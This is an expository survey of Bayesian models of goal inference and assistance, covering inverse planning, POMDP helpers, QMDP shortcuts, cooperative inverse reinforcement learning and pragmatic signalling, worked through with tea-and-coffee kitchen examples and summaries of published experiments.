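# Bayesian models of mutual assistance and whether they apply to human-AI teams

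## How an observer infers a partner's goal from actions

Two people are making breakfast in a shared kitchen without talking. One fills the kettle and switches it on. The other, waiting at the toaster, sees this and takes out a cup and tea bags. The first person then notices bread in the toaster and gets the butter out of the fridge.

Each partner worked out from a few movements what the other wanted, judged the guess good enough to act on, and avoided reaching for the same thing at the same time. A model of this behaviour therefore has to explain how people infer goals, when they step in, and who does what. In a Bayesian model, an observer starts with a probability for each goal the partner might have and revises those probabilities as the partner acts. "Mutual assistance" means that two agents each act partly to advance the other's goal, based on what they believe that goal to be. The term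 is a descriptive label for ideas from cognitive science, robotics and game theory, and no single theory goes by that name.

If only the person at the toaster had helped, this would be one-way assistance, in which a helper serves somebody else's goal and gets nothing back. In mutual assistance, the goals stay different (tea for one, toast for the other), and each person's plan mixes steps for their own goal with steps for their partner's. In teamwork on a shared goal, both people want the same outcome, such as breakfast on the table for four guests, and most of the difficulty lies in dividing the work. Researchers have modelled these cases separately. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) treated helping as a goal in its own right, which an onlooker can infer when one agent assists another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. In *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*,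 Tang, Stacy and colleagues studied agents that start without an agreed aim and converge on a joint goal despite tempting alternatives. Philosophers dispute whether such convergence counts as shared intention. All of these models need a way to infer what a partner wants from what the partner does.

### Planning, forwards and backwards

The standard way to describe goal-directed action is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (how things stand), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards or costs. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the present state and the action taken. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) gives the example of a head chef. The state covers the staff, the burners and the available ingredients, and the actions include delegating a task or cooking a dish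 in person. Sending a line cook for two eggs advances both a frittata and a soufflé, so the chef's goal can be hard to infer from that action alone.

Given a goal g, every action a in a state s has a value, Q. It is the immediate reward plus the expected value of carrying on as well as possible afterwards:

Q_g(s, a) = R_g(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_g(s′)

Here R_g is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V_g(s′) is the Q of the best action available in s′. If actions carry penalties instead of rewards, Q is negative and the best action has the smallest total remaining penalty.

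People do not always take the best action, so the models add some noise. The usual choice is the softmax rule, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ available to the agent. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1.

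So far the calculation runs from goals to actions. An observer needs the reverse, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

The denominator is the same for every goal and only rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The term P(actions | goal) splits into a product, because in an MDP the agent's choice at each moment depends on the current state and the goal and on nothing earlier. The transition probabilities drop out as well, since the kettle takes the same time to boil whatever the water is for. This leaves

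P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × ∏ P(action | state, goal)

with one factor for each action observed. Cognitive scientists call the procedure inverse planning: it infers a goal by asking which goal would make the actions sensible. The probabilities it produces are the posterior over goals.

Baker's survey of earlier work describes plan-recognition programs that inferred goals from actions by logic, and later ones that used Bayes' rule. The probabilistic programs did not model planning, so their designers had to specify in advance how likely each action was under each goal, or estimate it from a large record of past behaviour. Neither method works well in new situations. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, recovers a reward function from behaviour, but its inventors had not compared it with human judgement. In *Bayesian models of human action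 understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe combined the existing ideas of planning and Bayesian inference to explain how people understand action. In 2009, the same three researchers published the best-known version of this explanation and the first thorough tests of it on people.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose a cook stands in the middle of a long counter, with tea three steps to the left and coffee three steps to the right. The cook can only step left or right, and each step lowers the cook's utility by 1. β is 1, and the observer gives tea and coffee a probability of 0.5 each.

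The cook steps left. If the cook wants tea, that step carries a penalty of 1 and leaves a further penalty of 2, so its Q is −3. A step right would have carried a penalty of 1 and left 4, so its Q is −5. Under the softmax rule, a tea-drinker steps left with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.881. For a coffee-drinker the two Q values are swapped, so the probability of a left step is 0.119. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability that the cook wants tea is also 0.881. After a second step left, the observer multiplies by the same two likelihoods again, and the probability of tea rises to 0.982.

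In this layout the whole inference reduces to one line. If n is the number of steps left minus the number of steps right, then with equal priors

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βn))

Halving β to 0.5 has the same effect as halving the number of steps. The probability that the cook wants tea is only 0.731 after one step and takes two steps to reach 0.881. Doubling the penalty for each step would have the same effect as doubling β, so an observer cannot tell from the cook's steps whether the cook is careful or dislikes walking.

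| Goals considered | β | Prior on tea | Tea after one step left | Tea after two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | 1 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Tea, coffee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Tea, coffee | 1 | 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.858 |
| Tea, honey (beside the tea), coffee | 1 | 0.333 | 0.468 | 0.495 |

The result in the last row depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the honey stands next to the tea, and the observer counts it as a third possible goal. Steps to the left now support tea and honey equally, so the probability of tea can never exceed 0.5 however far the cook walks, even though the cook's actions are the same. Leaving a goal out is worse. If the cook is going to open a window on the left, an observer who considers only tea and coffee becomes confident in the wrong goal, giving tea a probability of 0.982, because the probabilities of the goals considered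 must add up to 1.

An observer who sets β too low mistakes a deliberate person for an erratic one and waits too long before helping. Setting it too high makes the observer act too early and bring the wrong tin. Even with a correct probability of 0.881, the observer must still decide whether to fetch the tea at once or watch for another step, which is a separate planning problem.

If the cook takes two steps left and then two steps right, the formula returns exactly 0.5, the same as before the cook moved, because the steps right cancel the steps left. Most onlookers, though, would think the cook had changed course for a reason.

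Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested judgements of this sort in 2009. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and rated, at various points along the path, how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with versions of inverse planning that assumed a single fixed goal, allowed the goal to change along the way, or allowed a subgoal, such as an errand on the way home. They also tested a simple rule that used only the latest movement. The fixed-goal version correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, the changing-goal version at 0.97 and the simple rule at 0.96, so on most paths planning added very little. It helped when a wall had a gap in it. A dot that went around the wall when it could have gone through the gap was probably not heading for the goal just behind the wall. People kept using that evidence even while the latest movements were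 ambiguous, which the simple rule could not do.

No version of the model performed best in every case. In one task, people watched an agent make the same detour several times, then predicted its route from a new starting point. Their answers correlated at 0.96 with the predictions of the version with subgoals, and at 0.54 with those of the changing-goal version. As in the honey problem, how well inverse planning works depends on which goals, and which kinds of goal, the modeller includes.

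### Adding beliefs and perception

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows the state of the world. Suppose the cook walks left, opens the tea cupboard, finds it empty and goes back for coffee. A person watching would infer that the cook wanted tea, believed there was some, and settled for second best, whereas an MDP observer registers only some movement to the left and more to the right. The difference matters to a helper who knows there is more tea in the pantry.

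Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the model to agents who cannot see everything around them. They replaced the MDP with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent plans using its beliefs about the state. In their central example, a student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). He can see the Korean truck from the door. He walks past it, looks behind a building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

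For a single action, the observer's calculation has four parts:

Pr(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ Pr(action | new belief, desires) × Pr(new belief | percept, old belief) × Pr(percept | situation) × Pr(old belief, desires, situation)

The rightmost factor is the prior. The factor to its left describes what the agent can see from its position, which the researchers computed from lines of sight. The next describes how a rational agent would update its belief after seeing that. The leftmost factor is the softmax choice, now applied to the updated belief and the agent's desires. The observer infers all the hidden quantities jointly, without needing to know any of them beforehand.

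Across 73 food-truck scenarios, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with people's average ratings of desires and at 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs. Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time to see which mattered. A version whose agent always knows the truth fell to 0.72 on desires and about zero on beliefs. A version that ignored the effort of moving fell to 0.75 and 0.10. A set of motion cues, with weights fitted to the data, nearly matched the full model on beliefs (0.77) but did worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, 176 people watched somebody search for three hidden food carts and inferred where the carts were. The full model correlated with their answers at 0.91 and the motion cues at 0.61.

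These are strong fits in a narrow setting. The researchers generated 78 scenarios but excluded five from the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved that way, so the results provide little evidence of how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense. The researchers also raise a more general problem, which is that people may expect each other to be more rational than they are. A model can then agree closely with human observers and still be wrong about the person they are observing. That is a defect in a machine that has to help the person, though not in a theory of human judgement.

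### When people plan badly

People are not optimal, and softmax noise accounts for this only in part, because it treats every departure from the best action as a random error. Much human error comes from not thinking far enough ahead. Someone who walks to the stove, finds that the pan is still in the dishwasher, and goes back for it made each movement deliberately but planned too few steps ahead.

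Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent's mistakes as the result of limited planning. Their agent searches for a plan but stops after examining a limited number of states, with the limit drawn at random for each search. It then carries out the most promising partial plan and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Such an agent backtracks and sometimes fails permanently. In one maze, the agent wants a blue gem but uses its only key on the nearest door, when it should have collected two more keys first.

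The observer works backward from actions to goals with a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of guesses and updates them as evidence arrives. Each guess pairs a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After each new observation, the observer extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened, and discards unlikely ones. It occasionally adds new guesses, so that a goal it dismissed early can return. This method is also practical in large worlds, where ordinary inverse planning is infeasible because it has to work out the best course of action for every goal from every state before it can begin.

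In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, the method's inferences correlated with average human judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that combined full planning with softmax noise. On one path where the agent turned back for a second key, the baseline continued to favour the wrong gem, because undoing earlier steps is not very improbable under softmax noise. The sample was small, and the comparison of accuracy is less one-sided than those correlations suggest. Three quarters of the way along the path, a version of the baseline that was given the whole path in advance identified the right goal more often than the method did in all four test domains. No real observer has the whole path in advance, and without it the baseline was much less accurate than the method in three of the four. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method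 on paths that five people had produced. At the three-quarter point, its first guess was right 79% of the time in the gem maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a task with five.

This repair matters more for assistance than readers might think from the modest numbers, because people most need help when their plans are going wrong. An observer that treats a failed attempt as evidence of a different goal will fail to help them when they need it most.

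### When nobody can list the goals

The remaining objection is that real goals are not limited to a list of three or five. The 2020 model also assumed a finite list, which its paper acknowledges as a limitation. The time needed to check every goal is proportional to the number of goals, which grows quickly. For example, nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words, each a possible goal.

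In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested a model of how observers guess which word someone is spelling with stacked letter blocks. People seem to think of possible goals as they watch, prompted by what the other person has already achieved. For example, seeing someone boil a kettle brings tea to mind. The model imitates this by using statistics about which subgoals tend to occur together, and in the block task it proposes words that would complete the letters already stacked. It then uses inverse planning to check whether the person's actions make sense as a way to spell each proposed word. Suppose someone places an "i" on top of "nk" while a "p" block is available. The model might propose "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on the "p", a method that only completes words would still favour "pink", but the model drops it because nobody trying to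 spell "pink" would cover the letter they needed next. The model also divides the weight of each new guess by the probability of having proposed it, so that a word is not judged more likely merely because it comes to mind easily.

One hundred people played the game and typed as many guesses as they liked. The researchers measured how far each model's guesses overlapped with theirs on a scale from 0 to 1. The new model scored 0.35. Exact inference over every possible word (145 to 807, depending on the round) scored 0.31, and word completion without the filter scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The guesses of two halves of the human group overlapped at 0.44. The new model came closest to people when it held two guesses at a time.

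The advantage over exact inference is small. When the first few letters suggested the wrong word, people stuck with it longer than versions of the model that tracked many guesses at once. The saving in computation is better supported. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* reports a running time of as little as 0.08 seconds per action, with accuracy that matches exact inference over as many as 800 goals.

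This partly answers the objection. The goals in the experiment were still English words that the available blocks could spell, so a complete list existed even though the model did not have to go through it. The proposals also rely on knowing which subgoals usually go together, which an observer knows in a familiar kitchen but may not know in an unfamiliar workplace or with a partner who has unusual aims. In those cases the observer may never guess the right goal, and the filter can only choose among the guesses it receives.

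## How a helper plans when it does not know the goal

Fetching the tea early saves the cook more walking, but the helper is more likely to guess the cook's goal correctly after watching one more step. The right choice depends on how useful the help would be, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much the next observation is likely to change the helper's guess.

### The goal as the hidden part of the world

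Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, turned this into a planning problem. Their helper watches a person who has picked one goal from a finite set, such as one of several dishes to cook. The helper sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the helper may use its turn to do nothing. Formally, the model is a list of nine items:

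⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩

S is the set of states and G the set of goals. A and A′ are the sets of actions open to the person and the helper, respectively. T gives the transition probabilities, and I_S and I_G give the starting probabilities of each state and goal. The person's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state under each goal. R gives the rewards, which are all the person's, so the helper does well exactly when the person does.

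If the helper knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which the person's behaviour was another source of randomness. Because it does not know the goal, it faces one of several such MDPs, one for each possible goal, and cannot tell which. This makes the problem a POMDP. Unlike in the food-truck experiments, this POMDP describes the observer, and what is hidden is the other person's goal. *NOPA* (2023), a design for a home assistant, has the same structure.

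After each of the person's actions, the helper updates its posterior by inverse planning, with π as the likelihood. Fern and colleagues start with a softmax rule for π and adjust it as the helper learns the person's habits. They also assume that the person responds only to the goal and the current state. The person may walk through a door because the helper has opened it, but never walks in a particular direction to tell the helper something.

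### Fetch now or watch another step

Suppose the helper in the tea-and-coffee kitchen can fetch one tin. Bringing the right tin before the cook has moved saves the cook 4 steps, and the saving falls by one for each step the helper waits. Bringing the wrong tin adds 6 steps at any point, and never fetching saves 0. As before, β is 1 and the two drinks start out equally likely.

Fetching at once is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If the helper waits one step, one of the drinks will have a 0.881 probability of being the cook's goal, whichever way the cook goes, and a correct fetch will still save 3. Waiting is worth 0.881 × 3 − 0.119 × 6 = 1.93, so the helper should wait.

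Now the cook steps left. Fetching the tea is worth 1.93. To value another wait, the helper considers both steps the cook might take next. With probability 0.79, the cook steps left again, the probability of tea rises to 0.982, and a fetch is worth 1.86. With probability 0.21, the cook steps back to the middle and the probability of tea returns to 0.5. The helper's best option is then to watch a third step before fetching, which is worth 0.17. Waiting is worth about 1.5 on average, less than the 1.93 from fetching now, so the helper should fetch now, even though it would probably be surer a step later.

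The helper also needs to be more certain the longer it waits. Before the cook moves, fetching beats doing nothing if the helper's guess has a probability above 0.6. After two steps, the probability must be above 0.75, because a correct fetch now saves less while a wrong one does as much harm as before. The cook's reliability also matters. With β at 0.5, seeing the cook take one step to the left raises the probability of tea only to 0.731. Fetching is then worth 0.58 and waiting 0.63, so the helper should wait to see a second step.

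### Assuming that the goal will soon be known

Working through every possible future is easy with two tins and a few steps, but it quickly becomes impossible. A common shortcut, QMDP, works out how good each helping action would be if the goal were known and averages the results:

value of action a = Σ P(g) × Q_g(s, a)

Q_g is the value of taking the action now and then acting as well as possible for goal g. Since acting that well requires knowing g, the calculation assumes that all doubt will disappear after the current step. In the kitchen, this makes waiting look better than it is:

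| Steps seen | Probability of tea | Fetch tea now | Wait (exact value) | Wait (QMDP value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −1 | 1.93 | 3 |
| One left | 0.881 | 1.93 | 1.50 | 2 |
| Two left | 0.982 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 1 |

After one step, the QMDP helper calculates a value of 1.93 for fetching and 2 for waiting, so it waits. Fetching at this step would have been better, and the extra wait reduces the value of its help by more than a fifth.

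The same assumption keeps QMDP from choosing an action just to gain information. Suppose the helper could ask "tea or coffee?", which takes as long as watching one step and annoys the cook by the equivalent of half a step. At the start, asking is worth 2.5 and waiting is worth 1.93. QMDP also values asking at 2.5, but it values waiting at 3 because it assumes the helper will learn the goal without asking, so its helper never asks.

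Fern and colleagues note that QMDP, one of the methods they use, often favours doing nothing when the goal is very uncertain. To address this, they search a few moves ahead before applying a shortcut. They tested this in a game where the helper opens doors for somebody collecting wood, food or gold, using simulated players based on recorded human play. Searching three moves ahead raised the share of actions saved from 54% to 62%, and the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

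In robotics the shortcut is also called hindsight optimization. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied it to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot adds movements of its own. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. When two objects both lie ahead, it can move forward without knowing which one the person wants, though no movement serves both once the hand is midway between them. Many earlier systems guessed a single goal and helped towards that, so they might give little help for long stretches in a cluttered scene.

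*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) explains why the shortcut is optimistic. A real robot has to choose one policy and accept its average cost over the goals. Hindsight optimization averages the costs of the best policy for each goal, as if the robot could look up the answer before choosing:

E_g [ min_π cost(π, g) ] ≤ min_π E_g [ cost(π, g) ]

This error does less harm with a joystick than in the kitchen. The person's inputs keep arriving whatever the robot does, and the robot can help a little while it watches. The kitchen helper must commit to one tin. Javdani and colleagues also had to keep the robot from treating its own movements as evidence of the person's goal. If the arm drifts towards a canteen because the robot has inferred that the person wants it, the drift must not count as further evidence for that inference. Their robot therefore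 infers the goal from the joystick inputs alone. People finished tasks faster with this system, though they tended to prefer a simpler one that gave them more control.

Another option is to draw one goal at random from the posterior and act on it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this with QMDP. QMDP was safer when pursuing one likely goal would put another out of reach, but it failed in a case with wrongly inferred goals, where the random draw sometimes helped.

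### How hard the exact problem is

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best helping policy is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has only one possible outcome. Problems in this class can be solved with a manageable amount of memory, but no known method solves the hardest of them in a manageable amount of time. The proof uses an unusual partner whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. People's actions usually reveal their goals earlier, so simple methods may still work well in ordinary cases.

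The researchers found one such case. Suppose each helping action only anticipates something the person might do, like opening a door, and a wrong guess carries no penalty. Suppose also that the person would act sensibly without help and always accepts help that suits the goal. The helper can then track which goals are still possible and offer the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by starting probability. Each refusal rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With 800 equally likely goals, as many as in the largest block-spelling puzzles, the person would refuse at most nine offers.

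The guarantee depends on wrong help being harmless. A helper who fetched the likeliest tin at each step would do badly in the kitchen, where a wrong guess does more harm than a correct one does good.

### When the person is a player too

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped treating the person as part of the environment. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R:

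⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S and T are again the states and transition probabilities, and A^H and A^R are the two players' actions. Θ is the set of things the human might want. Each member θ can be a single goal or a finer preference, such as how much the human values one product over another. The reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) depends on θ and is the same for both players. Both players know P₀, the starting probabilities of states and preferences, and γ discounts later rewards.

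At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes expected total reward. The robot doesn't want coffee for itself, but it gains when a human who wants coffee gets it. The robot therefore has a reason to find out whether the human wants coffee, and the human has a reason to let it know.

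Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot's learning from a human's actions can change how a sensible human should act. In their example, the human makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. The robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

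Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5, so a robot that expects expert behaviour gives people a reason to behave differently.

θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't, so the game reduces to a POMDP in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. The reduction assumes that the players settle on a pair of policies before the human learns θ, as if someone had programmed them both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

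Planning this way also takes a lot of computation. At every step the planner has to choose an action for the robot and a rule that tells the human what to do under each possible θ. With four actions for each player and ten recipes, that makes over four million combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced them to the robot's four actions. Since the human knows θ, the planner can work out the human's best reply to any robot plan without searching through all the rules. The method also allows for a human who makes softmax errors. It removes one exponential factor, but the planner still has to account for everything the robot might come to believe, which is still intractable in general.

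### Actions meant to be understood

A legible action is one that a person chooses partly because it makes their goal easy to infer. Making one paperclip and one staple is an example. A robot that expects people to act this way can draw stronger conclusions from what it sees. This is called pragmatic inference, after pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, described both sides with two equations, in which b is the robot's current belief:

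P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) × b(θ)

These are the softmax rule and Bayes' rule again, but Q now includes the value of the better help that a better-informed robot will give. The value of a human's action and the inference the robot should draw from it therefore depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to find actions and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

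In one example, the human wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad. The human pauses instead of adding spinach, which would have been the natural next step for a salad. A robot that expects the human to ignore its beliefs fails to work out the recipe. A pragmatic robot reasons that anyone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. In simulations with four recipes and β = 5, pragmatic robots with matching humans cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary inference. At β = 1, where the human acts almost at random and so cannot signal much, the success rates were 29% and 24%. The simulated humans behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed they would, so the 97% shows what is possible when the robot's model of the person is right.

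The kitchen example shows how strong the effect can be. A cook who ignores the helper loses 2 units of utility by stepping the wrong way. If the cook knows that the helper will fetch a tin after one step, the wrong step also forgoes a saving of 3 and incurs the penalty of 6, for a total difference of 11. At β = 1, the chance of a correct first step rises from 0.881 to 0.99998. A helper who knows this can be practically certain of the goal after one step, so waiting for that step is worth almost exactly 3, the value QMDP gave.

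But the helper may be wrong about whether the cook is signalling. Suppose fetching the wrong tin wastes 30 steps. A helper who thinks the cook is signalling will treat the cook's first step as conclusive and fetch a tin. If the cook is actually inattentive, fetching then loses 0.93 steps on average. A helper who expects an inattentive cook waits for the cook's second step and gains 1.13 steps.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) reports a similar problem with real people. In theory, a pragmatic robot does best with a human who is trying to teach it and worst with one who is simply doing the task. A robot that takes actions literally falls between the two with either human. In the experiments, the literal robot did better even when people were trying to teach. The proposed explanation is that people who are trying to teach sometimes just do the task. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026),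 Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues found that people can plan for an audience when they lay out keys for someone else to use. But a pragmatic robot needs people to do this in the way it expects.

Even two perfectly attentive partners may fail to understand each other. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human with a red and a blue button, and a robot that can pick up a red or a blue object. The human could press red to ask for the red object or to ask for the blue one, and either works as long as both partners follow the same rule. The equations allow either convention, so the partners need some other way to settle on one.

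### Settling the goal in one step

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fisac identified a class of assistance games in which the robot learns everything it needs to know from a single legible action. Their main example starts with two blocks in a stack. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The human wants either an L, which needs one new block on top and one at the side, in either order, or another shape, which needs both at the side.

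Suppose the human wants both blocks at the side, and the robot gives that goal a starting probability b. The human places a block at the side. A human working alone would always do this for the two-sided shape and half the time for the L, so ordinary inverse planning raises the probability of the two-sided shape to 2b / (1 + b). If b is 0.2, the new probability is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the L. Starting with a block on top would only have confirmed the robot's mistake, so the human has no way to get the right shape. Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one.

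Suppose the human takes the robot's inference into account. Someone who wants the L has a slight reason to start on top, because a block there removes all doubt, and an uncertain robot is slightly more likely to misplace its own block. A robot that follows this reasoning will infer from a block at the side that the human does not want the L, and will become certain of the two-sided shape, however unlikely that shape seemed at first.

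Lazarski and Fisac prove that in this class one round of such reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies for the whole task. The human plans for a robot that uses ordinary inference, and the robot interprets the human's action accordingly. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each goal has at least one best action for a human who reasons this way, and no action is best for two goals.
- Signalling is free, so the team does as well as if the robot had known the goal all along.
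- Both players are fully rational, which means that the result holds in the limit as β grows without bound.

Under these conditions, the goal becomes known after one step, as QMDP assumes, so the shortcut gives the exact answer. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

Each condition excludes familiar cases. There must be at least as many human actions as goals, so a cook who can only step left or right cannot distinguish tea, honey and coffee in one move. An action that suits several goals only narrows the possibilities, and Lazarski and Fisac leave that case to future work. The office-supplies game violates the condition that signalling require no sacrifice, because the human gives up 0.02 to signal. Full rationality is a strong requirement even in the block example. When b is below one third, the advantage of starting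 the L on top shrinks exponentially as the simpler robot the human imagines becomes more reliable. A human with limited precision may not act on such a small difference.

To address the worry that a robot may misread people, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so leaves them more in control even if its model of them is imperfect. This is true in the block task, where the literal robot builds the L whatever the person does. But it does not help the inattentive cook, whose one stray step leads the helper to bring the wrong tin, at a penalty of 30. The paper's tests are calculations on the block task, without human participants.

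### Learning to assist over many rounds

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (July 2026) model partners who develop an understanding through practice. In each round, the human learns the preference for that round and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. For example, a cook might make one gesture each morning and a helper might respond by bringing one tin. Both partners then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

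The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward obtained)

The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have received the most reward over all T rounds. The main theorem gives learning algorithms for the human and the assistant that run in a practical amount of time. With α set to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, their regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Their average reward per round therefore approaches at least 63% of the best pair's, but reducing the average shortfall tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the partners agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a series of actions, regret grows only as √T, which no method can improve on apart from logarithmic factors. The same tenfold reduction then takes 100 times as many rounds.

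The figure of 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing what each gesture should mean. With five gestures the helper can offer at most five tins, and the cook makes the gesture for whichever tin suits the day. Finding the five tins that satisfy the most preferences is a version of maximum coverage, a well-known hard problem. Each extra tin adds less than the one before, and efficient algorithms can use this to guarantee 63% of the best result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized methods exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

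The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the reward after each round, although real helpers often get no such reward. The human's job is harder. The human must run an algorithm that computes a good plan for both players from all past preferences, follow the human half of that plan, and change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The guarantee covers a pair that learns in this way, so little follows from it about an assistant whose user acts on impulse.

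The preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to what the players have done, no learning method works in every game. In one game with three preferences and only two human actions, the players fall short of the best fixed pair by at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they practise. Ordinary users are not adversaries, but the theorem does not cover a cook who tires of tea because the helper keeps bringing it. It also does not cover tasks in which one preference lasts through many steps, or games in which the assistant also knows something that the human does not. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list both as open problems.

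## How two agents plan when each helps the other

A helper with no goal of its own only has to work out what the other person wants. But when two people are each making breakfast, time one spends helping the other is time not spent on their own food. A model of mutual assistance therefore has to specify how much each agent values the other's success and how the two coordinate their choices without talking.

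Ullman and colleagues express the value of helping as a reward. An agent j who wants to help an agent i receives

R_j(S, A_j) = ρ × E[R_i(S, A_i)] − c(S, A_j)

Here S is the state, A_i and A_j are the two agents' actions, and c is the cost of j's action. E averages over the actions that j expects i to take. The weight ρ measures how much j cares about i's reward compared with j's own effort. A positive ρ makes j a helper, and a negative one makes j a hinderer, who gains when i loses. In the maze, a move costs 1 and standing still costs 0.1. Suppose a helper can clear a boulder from its partner's path in two moves, which costs 1.8 more than standing still for that long. If this adds 0.5 to the partner's expected reward, the helper will do it only when ρ is above 3.6.

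The agent that receives help in this model wants to reach an object and does not think about anyone else's goals. Two pure helpers would have nothing to do for each other, because neither would have a goal to help with. For help to run both ways, each agent needs a goal of its own as well. Leaving out the cost of effort, and writing r_A and r_B for Ann's and Ben's success at their own goals, this gives

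U_A = r_A + ρ r_B

U_B = r_B + ρ r_A

The weight has to apply only to Ben's own goal, not to everything he cares about. If Ann and Ben each put weight ρ on the other's total utility, then U_A = r_A + ρ U_B and U_B = r_B + ρ U_A. Solving these gives U_A = (r_A + ρ r_B) / (1 − ρ²). This grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, and when ρ is above 1, Ann is worse off if Ben's toast turns out well.

### Goodwill does not settle who does what

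Suppose Ann and Ben have one task each, and each has time to do only one of the two tasks. With ρ = 1, both want the highest total.

| | Ben does his own task | Ben does Ann's task |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does her own task | 10 | 6 |
| Ann does Ben's task | 6 | 8 |

If Ann thinks Ben will do his own task with probability p, doing her own task is worth 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p to her, and doing his task is worth 6p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 2p. She should do her own task if p is above 1/3, and the same calculation applies to Ben.

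Both matched outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning neither person can improve the total by changing tasks alone. This is true even of the swap, which both know is worth 2 less. In a third equilibrium, each does their own task with probability 1/3, and the total averages only 7.33.

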